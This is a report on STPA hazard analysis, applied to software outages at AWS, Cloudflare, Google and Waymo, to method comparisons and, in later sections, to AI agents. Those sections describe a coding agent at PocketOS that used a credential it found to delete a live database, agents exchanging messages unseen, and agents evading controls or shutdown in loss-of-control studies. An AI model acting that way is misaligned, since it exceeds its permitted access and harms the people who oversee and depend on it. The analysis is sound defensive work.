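A controller's process model can be wrong even if all its feedback is accurate. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a design flaw that Google found with STPA in the system that puts road closures on Google Maps. The system takes regular snapshots of an outside supplier's list of closures, compares each with the previous one, and sends only the differences to the map.

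Suppose 25th Street appears in a new snapshot, but the closure never reaches the map. The street is also in the next snapshot, so the system finds no difference and does not try again. Drivers continue to see an open road, though the presenters concluded that "No component failed." In the system's process model, the map matches the last snapshot, and the system gets no feedback from the map to correct this.

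Outside disturbances can also enter the loop. In the Handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes should engage on landing. On a very wet runway, the wheels may slide instead of spinning, so the brake controller treats the aircraft as still in the air and does not brake. An analyst who asks why the wheel-speed reading might be wrong may well think of water. Asking the same question about the bread shop's door sensor is less likely to bring to mind the banner that blew through it.

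A second controller can interfere with the first. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The lock blocked the command but did not cancel it. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed and killed him. Drawing both controllers above the same door would prompt an analyst to ask what happens when their commands conflict.

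### Connections that can stay hidden

STPA is better at finding connections that a system needs but lacks than ones that exist without anyone knowing. The missing notice to Google's engineers is easier to find because they are responsible for stopping bad cuts, which implies that they need it. The bread forecaster reads the staffing team's file of opening hours, but no responsibility in the system implies that it should. An analyst could still find that connection by asking why sales per hour might be wrong and then reading the code, but might stop after listing causes such as a broken till and a late data transfer.

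The quality of the scenarios therefore depends on who writes them and how widely they search. Leveson and Thomas recommend including experts on the system's design and operation, and warn that their detailed guide to possible causes is "almost surely incomplete".

Experts can also share a false belief. At Moerdijk, the designers and operators all thought ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. An analyst who asked them about a runaway reaction would probably have heard that it was impossible. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the hazard analysis and continuing to check whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, that would have meant watching for changes in the catalyst, which had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though without an explosion.

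## Would STPA have found these failures in advance?

Leveson and Thomas claim at the start of the *STPA Handbook* that engineers can use STPA to identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, when previously they found them only once a system was in operation. They also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. In some of these comparisons, the analysts hadn't been told about a past accident, and only STPA found its cause. They support these claims with a footnote referring readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

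To test this claim properly, analysts would apply STPA to a new system before anything had gone wrong, then date their list of scenarios and lock it away. Over the next few years, somebody else would record every serious failure and check whether it was on the list. For comparison, a second team would spend the same number of hours analysing the same system with another method.

The length of the list of scenarios would matter, as well as the number of actual failures it included. Suppose a team lists 300 scenarios and the system then has ten serious failures, eight of which were on the list. Engineers would have had to work through all 300 scenarios to prevent those eight. A list of 3,000 scenarios might include all ten failures but be less useful, because engineers would have to work through ten times as many scenarios to prevent two more.

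A company is unlikely to run this test in full, because it would have to leave known faults in place to see whether they caused outages. The best practical substitute is to give analysts the original design documents of a system that later failed, without telling them about the failure.

### The AWS outage, analysed afterwards

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 began in the software that tells other programs where to find DynamoDB, a database service that many products depend on. In Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis*, a blogger with no inside knowledge of AWS tried to work out whether STPA would have exposed the fault beforehand.

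Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB sits behind many load balancers, which share out incoming requests, and its DNS entry has to change as they fill up or fail. A program called the Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service.

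According to AWS's summary, which the blogger quotes, the outage developed in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the active one, began applying it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor caught up and overwrote the newer plan with its old one in the us-east-1 region. Its check was by then out of date.
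4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan that had just become active.
5. DynamoDB's directory entry for the region was now empty, and the system was in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan.

This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Checking a plan's age only at the start of an update was safe as long as updates were quick.

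The blogger used AWS's summary to draw a control structure in which the Planner controls two Enactors, which control Route 53. The four control actions are issuing a plan, adding it to Route 53, making it active and deleting it. The main hazard is that the active plan is bad, for example because it lists unhealthy load balancers.

Working through the four actions produced 13 unsafe control actions, two of which closely match the outage. In one, an Enactor deletes the active plan. The standard next question is whether the Enactor has information about which plan is active. It apparently did not check, and its clean-up selected plans by age alone, so it would delete the active plan if that plan was old enough. In the other, there is no active plan and none becomes active, which is how the system got stuck.

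The blogger concluded that the analysis had found all the contributing causes, and that it might have taken two hours if it hadn't had to be explained to readers. The post quotes estimates of up to $600 million in insured losses from the outage.

### How much hindsight got in

Entropic Thoughts warns readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once one knows that it happened. The blogger's precautions included applying the steps as mechanically as possible and using the outage timeline only to work out how the system was built. John Thomas, the Handbook's co-author, and Ruben Barroso of Google reviewed a draft.

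The precautions helped, but the source material was still biased. AWS wrote its summary to explain the outage, so it describes the parts that failed and omits most of the others. An engineer starting from the full design would have had many more components to consider. The blogger also added a second hazard, that storage for plans is nearly full, and admitted choosing it because it had contributed to the outage.

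Some of the findings also came from the outage rather than from the method. In the control structure, the Enactors can query Route 53 to find out which plan is active. Later in the post, the blogger infers from the description of the outage that the Enactors do not use this feedback before deleting a plan, and lists the missing feedback as a discovery. The final list also includes the Enactors' reliance on outdated checks, but the worked steps derive that problem only for the Planner. The claim to have found every contributing cause is therefore too strong.

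The blogger also treated scenarios unequally, assuming that AWS's engineers had dealt with slow health checks and bugs in the planning algorithm but making no such assumption about deletion of the active plan. Someone doing the analysis before the outage would have had no reason to treat that scenario differently, and might have assumed that AWS had dealt with it too.

An AWS engineer could have argued convincingly that the clean-up should never delete the active plan, because the active plan is normally the newest and the clean-up deletes only much older ones. To see the mistake, somebody would have had to imagine one Enactor falling far behind another. The operators and designers at Moerdijk were just as sure that their catalyst could not react.

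The analysis is good evidence that STPA would have led a team to ask whether an Enactor could delete the active plan, but much weaker evidence that the team would have answered correctly.

The blogger's most interesting results are the problems that did not occur in October, because the blogger could not have copied them from the timeline. For example, an Enactor might reject a good plan because the active plan, though bad, is newer. The system might also have trouble starting from scratch, with no plans in Route 53. If AWS checked whether these problems could happen and published its findings, that would test the method better than the match with the outage does.

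### The publisher of Cloudflare's feature file

The following analyses of the Cloudflare outage and the San Francisco blackout are original to this report. They also start from causes that are already known, so they can show which question leads to a fault but not whether a team would have asked it in time.

At Cloudflare, a change in database permissions made the feature file too big for the newer proxy to load. The controller is the publisher, the program that builds and sends out the file, and the controlled process is the set of proxies that read it.

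- **Hazard:** The proxies have no feature file that they can use.
- **Control action:** Send a new feature file.
- **Unsafe control action:** The publisher sends a new file when the proxies cannot load it.

An analyst could write this unsafe control action without knowing about the limit of 200 features, by asking when sending a file would be unsafe. But this works only if the diagram shows the file as a command. Because the file is a list of features, an engineer could easily label it as data, and then nobody would test it against the four types of unsafe control action.

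The next step is to ask why the publisher would send such a file. The workshop slides by Klein and colleagues give a standard form for this question, in which the analyst states the true condition of the system and asks why the feedback would not show it. Here the question is "Why would the list of columns be wrong, even though the table of features is correct?" Possible answers include a missing column, an old copy of the list and duplicate rows.

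The analyst can ask that question only after drawing an arrow from the database to the publisher. Cloudflare's engineers probably would have drawn it, since they knew about the connection. Finding the actual cause also requires an arrow from the database engineers to the permissions that determine what the publisher can see. The team responsible for the feature file had little reason to draw that one because it took the permissions for granted. Starting with the database engineers as the controller wouldn't have helped either, unless they knew that another team's query depended on the permissions they were about to change.

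A team could still have prevented most of the damage without finding the cause. Reversing the unsafe control action gives the requirement that the publisher must not send a file that the proxies cannot load. Engineers could meet it by loading each new file on a test machine first. That would catch a file that was too big even if nobody had foreseen the reason.

The diagram would also have exposed a missing feedback connection from the proxies to the publisher. To keep the proxies supplied with a usable file, the publisher needs a signal showing whether they loaded the last one. Cloudflare's publisher kept producing files while proxies were crashing, so it either received no such signal or did not act on it.

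The requirement would not have protected customers from a file that loaded but was wrong. To catch such a file, the analysts would have needed to identify a second hazard, such as incorrect bot scores, and the publisher would have needed a way to check whether the scores made sense.

### The agents who answer Waymo's cars

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic signals faster than its remote assistance agents could answer them. In STPA terms, the agents are the controller and the cars waiting for advice are the controlled process.

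- **Hazard:** A car stands in traffic and cannot proceed.
- **Control action:** Confirm that it is safe to cross.
- **Unsafe control action:** The agents confirm a safe crossing too late, when the car is already blocking the road.

This comes directly from the standard type for actions at the wrong time. The analyst then asks why the agents would be late to answer a correct request from the car. One answer is that they are busy with other cars. Experienced analysts think of queues. In Klein and colleagues' teaching example, an engineer tries to undo a faulty software release, but the command gets stuck behind other requests because resources are limited and nothing gives emergencies priority.

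An analyst is more likely to think of a queue at Waymo if the diagram shows more than one car. With one car and one agent, the analyst would probably blame a late answer on a poor video link or a distracted agent. If two cars share the agent, the analyst would naturally ask what happens when both need help. The AWS analysis includes two Enactors for the same reason, and the blogger argues that even the shallowest STPA should include at least two copies of any duplicated controller. At Waymo the duplicated parts are the cars being controlled, and an analyst could easily draw the whole fleet as one box labelled "cars".

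A diagram with two cars would still not reveal the risk from a blackout. It also needs the traffic signals and their shared power supply, because a failure of that supply makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. Control structures usually leave out such physical relationships, so someone on the team would have to suggest adding them.

Even if the team had listed the right scenario, it would have had to judge the scenario's size itself, because STPA does not produce numbers. Waymo's agents had coped with smaller outages, so a team might have written "the agents fall behind when many signals fail" and concluded that existing staffing covered it. A numerical requirement would have been harder to dismiss. For example, if agents must answer within one minute even when every car in a district requests help at once, somebody has to estimate how many cars that is and how long an answer takes.

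The diagram might have been more useful for Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the surge of requests from cars had also slowed. If the analysts had drawn both the cars' requests and the emergency services' calls going to the same overstretched organisation, they could have asked whether one would delay the other, and answered without knowing anything about the power grid.

### Students with three methods

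Experiments avoid some of the problems of hindsight because the participants do not know what the researchers hope to find. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault tree analysis and FMEA, the two most common older methods. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven.

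Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software. Most had little experience with safety analysis.

| Method | Average share of listed requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
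|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. The students did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use than the other methods.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all the real items that a search finds. Nobody knew how many real requirements there were, so they divided each group's count by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%. The sum would be higher if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. Either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the total includes duplicates. The figures therefore show each method's share of the combined count,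 in which a requirement that all three groups found could appear three times.

Some of STPA's advantage came from the extra time groups spent on it. Groups using STPA produced about 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA but took 23% longer, so they produced only about 10% more per minute. They produced about 45% more per minute than groups using fault trees.

The second measure may have favoured STPA. The researchers sorted requirements into types, such as missing input and missing feedback, based partly on a classification from Leveson's own book. A method that directs people to look for missing feedback should do well on a scale that includes it.

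The statistics on requirements also rest on only nine lists, three for each method, because each group handed in one list per task. None of the systems came with a known accident for the students to find, and the researchers did not count how many of the requirements were unnecessary. The experiment is good evidence that beginners write more with STPA, but it provides little evidence about whether they would find the connection that later causes an accident.

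### FMEA and STPA on the same car

In a later study, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found much less difference between the two methods. They applied both to a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. They noted that people who had developed STPA, or helped develop it, had carried out the earlier comparisons of it with methods such as FMEA. In one of those comparisons, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from both official analyses.

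One researcher had already analysed the braking system with STPA for an earlier paper. A second, with long experience in industry, then used FMEA on the same documents without reading the STPA results. Both took as long as they needed, which was roughly the same amount of time.

STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. In Sulaman and colleagues' detailed list, 13 of the FMEA hazards match only 11 from STPA, because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. STPA therefore found 11 hazards that FMEA missed, and FMEA found eight that STPA missed. The paper reports 13 hazards as common to both methods, which would leave only nine unique to STPA, but its percentages fit the count of 11.

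With either count, each method missed hazards that the other found. The hazards that only FMEA found included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, poor operating system performance, and an attacker pretending to be a sensor. This is hard to reconcile with the Handbook's statement that STPA found everything the older methods did, although that statement concerns causes and this study counted hazards. STPA did give more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals.

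The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. The detailed list has 30 distinct hazards. FMEA found 19 of them, and STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA also found 58% of all the hazards in the system, then the total is

22 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 38,

so about eight are missing from both lists. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that finding a hazard with one method makes it neither more nor less likely that the other will find it. If some hazards are obvious to everybody, the true total is higher. If each method is suited to different hazards, the total is lower.

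The category most relevant to unmodelled couplings is hazards from interactions between components. Both methods found the same three of these, STPA found two more, and FMEA found none that STPA missed. Leveson would predict this pattern, but two hazards are very few, and because one person used each method, the difference could come from the people rather than the methods. Sulaman and colleagues defined an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they did not report the number of irrelevant ones.

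The nuclear industry also found that engineers had to combine several methods. It sponsored a comparison of six approaches to analysing digital control systems in power plants. The four main approaches were STPA, event trees and two forms of FMEA. No single method was sufficient, according to a summary published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### A fire at a fertiliser plant

The closest thing to a blind test is a study of a fertiliser plant. In her 2026 paper, Leveson calls this study the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. People and software both controlled the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP and recommended 436 actions.

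The team did not notice that a valve supplying seal gas had to close whenever the methanator, a reactor, shut down automatically. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant started operating.

A separate team of experts later analysed the same system with STPA. Nobody had told them about the fire, and they could use only information that existed before the plant opened. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the system less well. According to Leveson, only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant later made.

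This is much better evidence than an analysis by somebody who already knows the answer. It also concerns the kind of fault that matters most here, because the designers had left out a connection that the valve and the methanator needed. The HAZOP team missed it despite considering hundreds of other problems. Leveson also says that HAZOP did not adequately consider common causes that defeat supposedly independent safeguards.

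However, the choice of plant gave STPA an advantage. HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so STPA could not do worse on that incident. A fairer comparison would include accidents at plants whose owners had used STPA, with a HAZOP team looking for what STPA had missed. It would also include faults that the original HAZOP caught, to see whether STPA would have caught them too.

The STPA team could ask other people questions about the system. The answers had to come from material that existed before the fire, but Leveson does not say whether the people answering knew about the fire. Anyone who did could have unintentionally given a hint, for instance by answering a question about the valve at unusual length. Leveson also does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, compared with HAZOP's 436, so readers cannot tell how many scenarios the team wrote to find the one that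 mattered.

Leveson developed STPA, and Thomas appears to have co-written the study, so neither the study nor her account of it is independent. She does acknowledge that there is little evidence. The Handbook refers to "many evaluations and comparisons" with older methods, but eight years later she wrote that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP. She added that many published comparisons were biased against STPA because they set HAZOP experts against people new to STPA. She called for more studies of costs and of the performance of trained analysts.

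### Google's hundreds of scenarios

Google began using STPA on large software systems in 2020 and has the most experience of doing so. In the USENIX article, its engineers report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems before they led to an outage, then dealing with them through a mixture of quick fixes and planned redesign. Each analysis took "engineer-weeks of work". The engineers also report anticipating problems like the 2021 quota outage in many other systems.

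Klein and colleagues report that the analysis that found the flaw in Google Maps' road closures took 26 hours of engineers' time, and estimate that fixing the flaw after release would have taken months. They say the flaw never caused an incident because engineers corrected the design first.

These analysts did not know the answer because there had been no outage, which makes Google's experience valuable in a way that the AWS analysis is not. The road-closure flaw is also convincing in itself, because it is visible in the design and needs no accident to prove it was real.

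The hundreds of other scenarios are harder to assess because Google's engineers did not publish the list. Some would probably have caused serious outages, while others might have needed conditions so unlikely that they would never have happened. The training slides include a chart for sorting fixes by effort and impact, with one corner labelled "thankless tasks", so Google evidently expects some fixes not to be worth doing.

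Sorting the scenarios could take more work than the analysis itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two engineers spend three weeks on an STPA and produce 200 scenarios. If it takes half a day to check whether each scenario is possible, the checking takes 100 working days, compared with 30 for the analysis. Both together could still cost much less than a major outage, but "engineer-weeks" would be a poor guide to the total work.

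Google's accounts also have no comparison group. An ordinary design review by equally good engineers in the same number of weeks would have found some of the same flaws. The article and the slides both come from engineers who promote STPA within Google and had every reason to choose their best examples. Neither gives the number of outages that later occurred in systems Google had analysed, or how many of those outages the analysis had already listed.

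## Can STPA cope with AI agents?

STPA works best when a system's control structure stays the same. An AI agent can change that structure after the analysis is finished by finding a password, installing a tool or starting to exchange messages with another agent, and the analysts will not have examined the actions this makes possible. The agent's process model is also harder to inspect than an ordinary program's. Google's engineers could read the rightsizer's code to see which usage figure it relied on, but no line of code in a language model shows whether it is treating a database as live or as a test copy.

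### Diagrams that go out of date

Self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration while running, already posed a milder form of this problem. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to cover them. Its control structure includes the software that makes these changes, so analysts test that software's actions too. It also sorts the changes into four types by what engineers can establish in advance.

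The same types can describe an agent gaining access to something new. This table gives invented examples involving the grocery chain's agent.

| Type | What engineers can establish in advance | Example of new access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety | A tool that draws charts |
| I | The system chooses from a fixed list, and every option is safe in all conditions | One of several read-only copies of the sales records |
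| II | The system chooses from a fixed list, but an option may be safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check first | Permission to change till settings while the shops are closed |
| III | Nobody can list the options, or show that they are safe, before the system runs | Any password the agent finds in the company's files |

An agent that can search files and run commands belongs to Type III, for which Diemert and Weber require the system to assess each option at run time. Hazard analysis can help engineers decide what this check should look for, but it cannot replace the check. The extended method has had little testing. Diemert and Weber applied it to three systems that other researchers had described.

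The unreadable process model is a more familiar problem, because STPA has always covered human operators. Analysts cannot read a pilot's mind, so they ask what might lead a pilot to wrongly believe the aircraft is still in the air, and they can ask the same kind of question about an agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on this similarity in applying STPA to systems that contain AI, but cautions that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it could deceive.

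In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) also compare agents with fallible staff. Since nobody can check every combination of situation and action for an agent, they recommend concentrating on the interface between the agent and the rest of the system. They warn about misleading tools, such as one labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. The token at PocketOS was misleading in a similar way.

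Analysts can allow for partners that come and go if they know to expect them. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, which Leveson supervised, extends STPA to look for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers. For example, two controllers may each leave a task to the other, or authority may pass between them at the wrong moment. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

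This method seems well suited to a planned team of agents in which nobody has the job of checking the final result. It would have helped less with the OpenAI agents that shared a message board, because an analyst who believed they were isolated would not have analysed them as a team.

Barrett and colleagues leave interacting agents and self-modifying systems for future work. They also note that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every hazard. They suggest that if designers cannot draw an effective control structure for a very advanced AI, the attempt is still useful because it shows that the designers should not build the system.

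### A calendar agent with three tools

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the problem of a changing structure by choosing an agent with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, and it can list events, change an event and send an email.

In the paper's example, the user adds treatment for a sexually transmitted disease to their calendar for noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move it to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment. The private information passes from the calendar to the email through the text the model has read, with no attacker or broken tool involved.

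To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone with a stake in the agent, including people who only receive its emails. They write down what each person values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value timely communication, so another loss is late news of a change. The researchers then ask which behaviour could lead to each loss and which losses are important enough to address. For the calendar agent, this gives two requirements:

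- **REQ1:** Emails about an event include only essential details, and leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

This is a shortened form of STPA. The paper includes no control structure for the calendar agent and does not check its actions against the four types of unsafe control action. Those steps prompt analysts to consider problems they had not already thought of. For example, an analyst checking the timing of "change an event" might ask what happens if the agent moves a meeting when people are already on their way.

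A language model might not reliably follow a requirement written as a sentence, such as REQ1. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a precise rule, which separate software would enforce by checking every tool call before it runs. REQ1 becomes a rule about data flow. An event's details are private to the people attending it, anything derived from them is at least as private, and an email must not contain information its recipient is not allowed to see. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the agent must not tell him about it. REQ2 becomes a rule about order. After each change to an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee.

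The ordering rule alone would have allowed the leak, since the agent did send an email after moving the meeting. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same limitation in its software for controlling the order of an agent's actions. The software can stop an agent from releasing a program before a person has approved it, but it cannot stop the agent from including a secret in a permitted call.

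The enforcement software would block some information flows or sequences of tool calls, require others, allow others without asking the user, and ask the user about doubtful ones. These policies can conflict. The most cautious one in the paper blocks all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, and REQ2 then requires it to email the attendees. A more flexible policy removes unrelated events from the model's context before it writes the email, so it could tell Bob the new time without seeing the medical appointment.

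To apply a rule about private data, the software needs information on which data is private and which tools send data elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, provides only a minimal, optional version of this information. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also read "unsure", in which case the software would prompt the user.

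A wrong label would defeat the rule. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, and suggest using trusted vendors or certification for other tools. But even a label written in good faith could be wrong. The founder of PocketOS, for example, would presumably have labelled the token as a way to manage domains.

Doshi and colleagues checked their design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that violates a rule. When the design lacked the protective policies, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the policies in place, it found no violations. It also confirmed that useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants. This second check was important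 because a design that blocked every action would also have produced no leaks.

The search would miss a leak that needed an unmodelled tool or a sequence longer than the set limit. It also grows quickly as tools are added. Three tools give 59,049 possible sequences of ten calls, while 20 tools give about 10 trillion. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

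They deliberately chose a narrow agent. They think general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their scope is so wide that people struggle to state precise safety requirements. The Cursor agent at PocketOS, which could search files and run commands, was much closer to a general-purpose agent.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that rules derived from STPA require somebody to list the hazards at design time. It proposes checking each action, just before it takes effect, against policies and the current state of the system. This would help when the danger depends on something that changes, such as whether a volume holds live data. But somebody must also write those policies in advance, and a person who has not thought of deletion as a danger is unlikely to write a policy about it.

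### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader agent, which writes and runs code inside a company that develops AI. They based this generic company on public material from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They used three methods to examine how the company might lose the ability to limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time, and each produced a different kind of finding.

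Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) uses ideas similar to STPA's at an earlier stage, when there may be only a written description of how people intend to run a system. It revealed gaps in the published descriptions, which, for instance, named somebody with authority to expand a model's deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have given someone that authority without announcing it.

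STPA identified ways the intended controls could fail. The control structure had three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent itself. In one unsafe control action, the safety staff shut the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output. In one loss scenario, they recognise the need to act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm. It revealed ways that well-designed controls could weaken gradually, such as staff approving one reasonable exception to the agent's permissions after another. This matters especially when the control structure is changing, because a single small exception is unlikely to make anybody redraw its diagram.

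Carlucci and colleagues could use STECA and STPA in their standard form, but they had to override FRAM's assumption that the performance of technology varies little, because that is not true of AI agents. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so the FRAM analysis does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

They warn that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, but they did not test how large the differences would be. In the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, two researchers using different methods on the same car system agreed on only 11 of 30 hazards. This gives some reason to expect large differences, although the different methods may account for much of that disagreement.

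The lack of operational data is a greater limitation. FRAM is designed for direct observation of how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies intend to operate. They had no incident histories or records of how many changes each reviewer handles, so they could not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice and chose not to rank them by likelihood or severity.

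The researchers discarded some of their early FRAM findings. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and another was an ordinary software quality problem. This is a modest check, but they made these judgements themselves, without feedback from a company that could compare the findings with its own systems.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would have missed. Their conclusion is convincing because testing a model cannot reveal who has authority to shut it down. But the study does not show how many of the findings are true of any real company, or how many real hazards the methods missed.

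### Having a language model draft the analysis

If an agent's tools and permissions change often, analysts have to update the control structure and repeat the analysis often. Google's analyses took weeks of engineers' time, which would be too slow for a team that gives its agent a new tool every few days. Language models could make repeating the analysis practical.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with human supervision. They wrote that they would not have anticipated many of the hazards otherwise, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous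 conditions.

The length of the list is a poor measure of its quality. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard or knowledge repository for monitoring performance and feedback. In the Handbook, a hazard is a dangerous state of the system, so a missing feature doesn't qualify. A long list also takes time to review. At five minutes each, the original 1,159 hazards would take a developer almost 100 hours.

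Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. They did not measure how many of the 50 were real or how many others the model had missed. They warn against relying on language models to automate the whole analysis, and note that developers without safety training may analyse a system superficially even with a model's help.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that leaves less of the process to the model. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates four blank entries for each control action, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type. A control structure with 15 control actions gives 60 entries, but the software creates none for an action the model left out of the structure.

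The tool ran with five models on descriptions of an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No expert checked the lists, so the longer ones may contain more real problems, more repetition or both.

They also applied STPA to the tool itself, since a tool that drafts safety analyses can cause harm by inventing a safety standard or leaving no record of how it reached a result. They used this analysis to derive eight principles for governing such tools, such as logging every request to the model. They then had the tool analyse its own design. The analyses it produced with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight principles, while those it produced with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered three.

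Those scores don't measure accuracy. The models' instructions already contained the eight principles, and a program searched each analysis for keywords to judge which principles it covered. Across three runs, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 principles when given none and 3.0 when given all eight. A language model judging the same analyses agreed only moderately with the keyword program (kappa = 0.39). Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineer has scored the results. So neither their study nor Hong and colleagues' study shows what share of real hazards a language model finds.

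In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave the tool a 66-word description of itself that omitted the step in which it compares the results of several models. The resulting analysis did not cover the principle about that step, but it did when they supplied a longer description with more detail about the same components. Faster drafting would help analysts keep up with changes they know about, but somebody would still have to notice that an agent had gained a new connection and add it to the description.

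### Applying STPA to the PocketOS deletion

The following analysis is original to this report. Like the analyses of Cloudflare and Waymo, it starts from a known cause. The controller is the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database, and the controlled process is the storage at Railway.

- **Hazard:** The live database is missing or due for deletion.
- **Control action:** Delete a volume.
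- **Unsafe control action:** The agent deletes a volume when the volume holds live data.

This unsafe control action is easy to write if the diagram has an arrow showing that the agent can delete volumes. PocketOS had no reason to draw that arrow before the incident. Its diagram would probably have shown the agent editing code and running commands in the test environment, and Crane, the founder, using the token to manage web domains. An analyst who tested every action on that diagram would still not have considered the agent deleting a volume.

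A broader description of the agent's actions would have helped. The agent could run commands, so an analyst could write "the agent runs a command when the command destroys live data" without knowing about the token. The analyst would then explain how a command from the test environment could reach live data. One obvious way is that the agent might find a credential, such as a password or token, that works on the live system.

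The analyst would then have to find out whether the agent could reach any such credential. Crane believed the token was for managing domains, so that is all he could have told the analyst.

The analyst could have found the answer without relying on Crane's memory, by running the same file search as the agent and then trying the token on an empty volume created for the purpose. That test would have shown that the token could delete storage. Both checks are quick, and a careful analyst might make them, but none of STPA's four steps specifically requires them. An analyst in a hurry might write "the agent uses a live credential" and cross it out after talking to Crane.

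An analyst using STPA would also have asked what feedback the controller received. A controller that deletes volumes needs to know what each one contains and whether anything is using it. Crane complained that Railway's API gave no warning that a volume held live data or was in use, a gap the analyst could have found in advance.

### Limiting what credentials can do

PocketOS could have prevented the deletion without predicting how the agent would come across the token. Reversing the unsafe control action gives a requirement that the agent must not delete live data, and one way to meet it is to restrict credentials:

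**Requirement:** No credential that the agent can reach may permit the deletion of live data.

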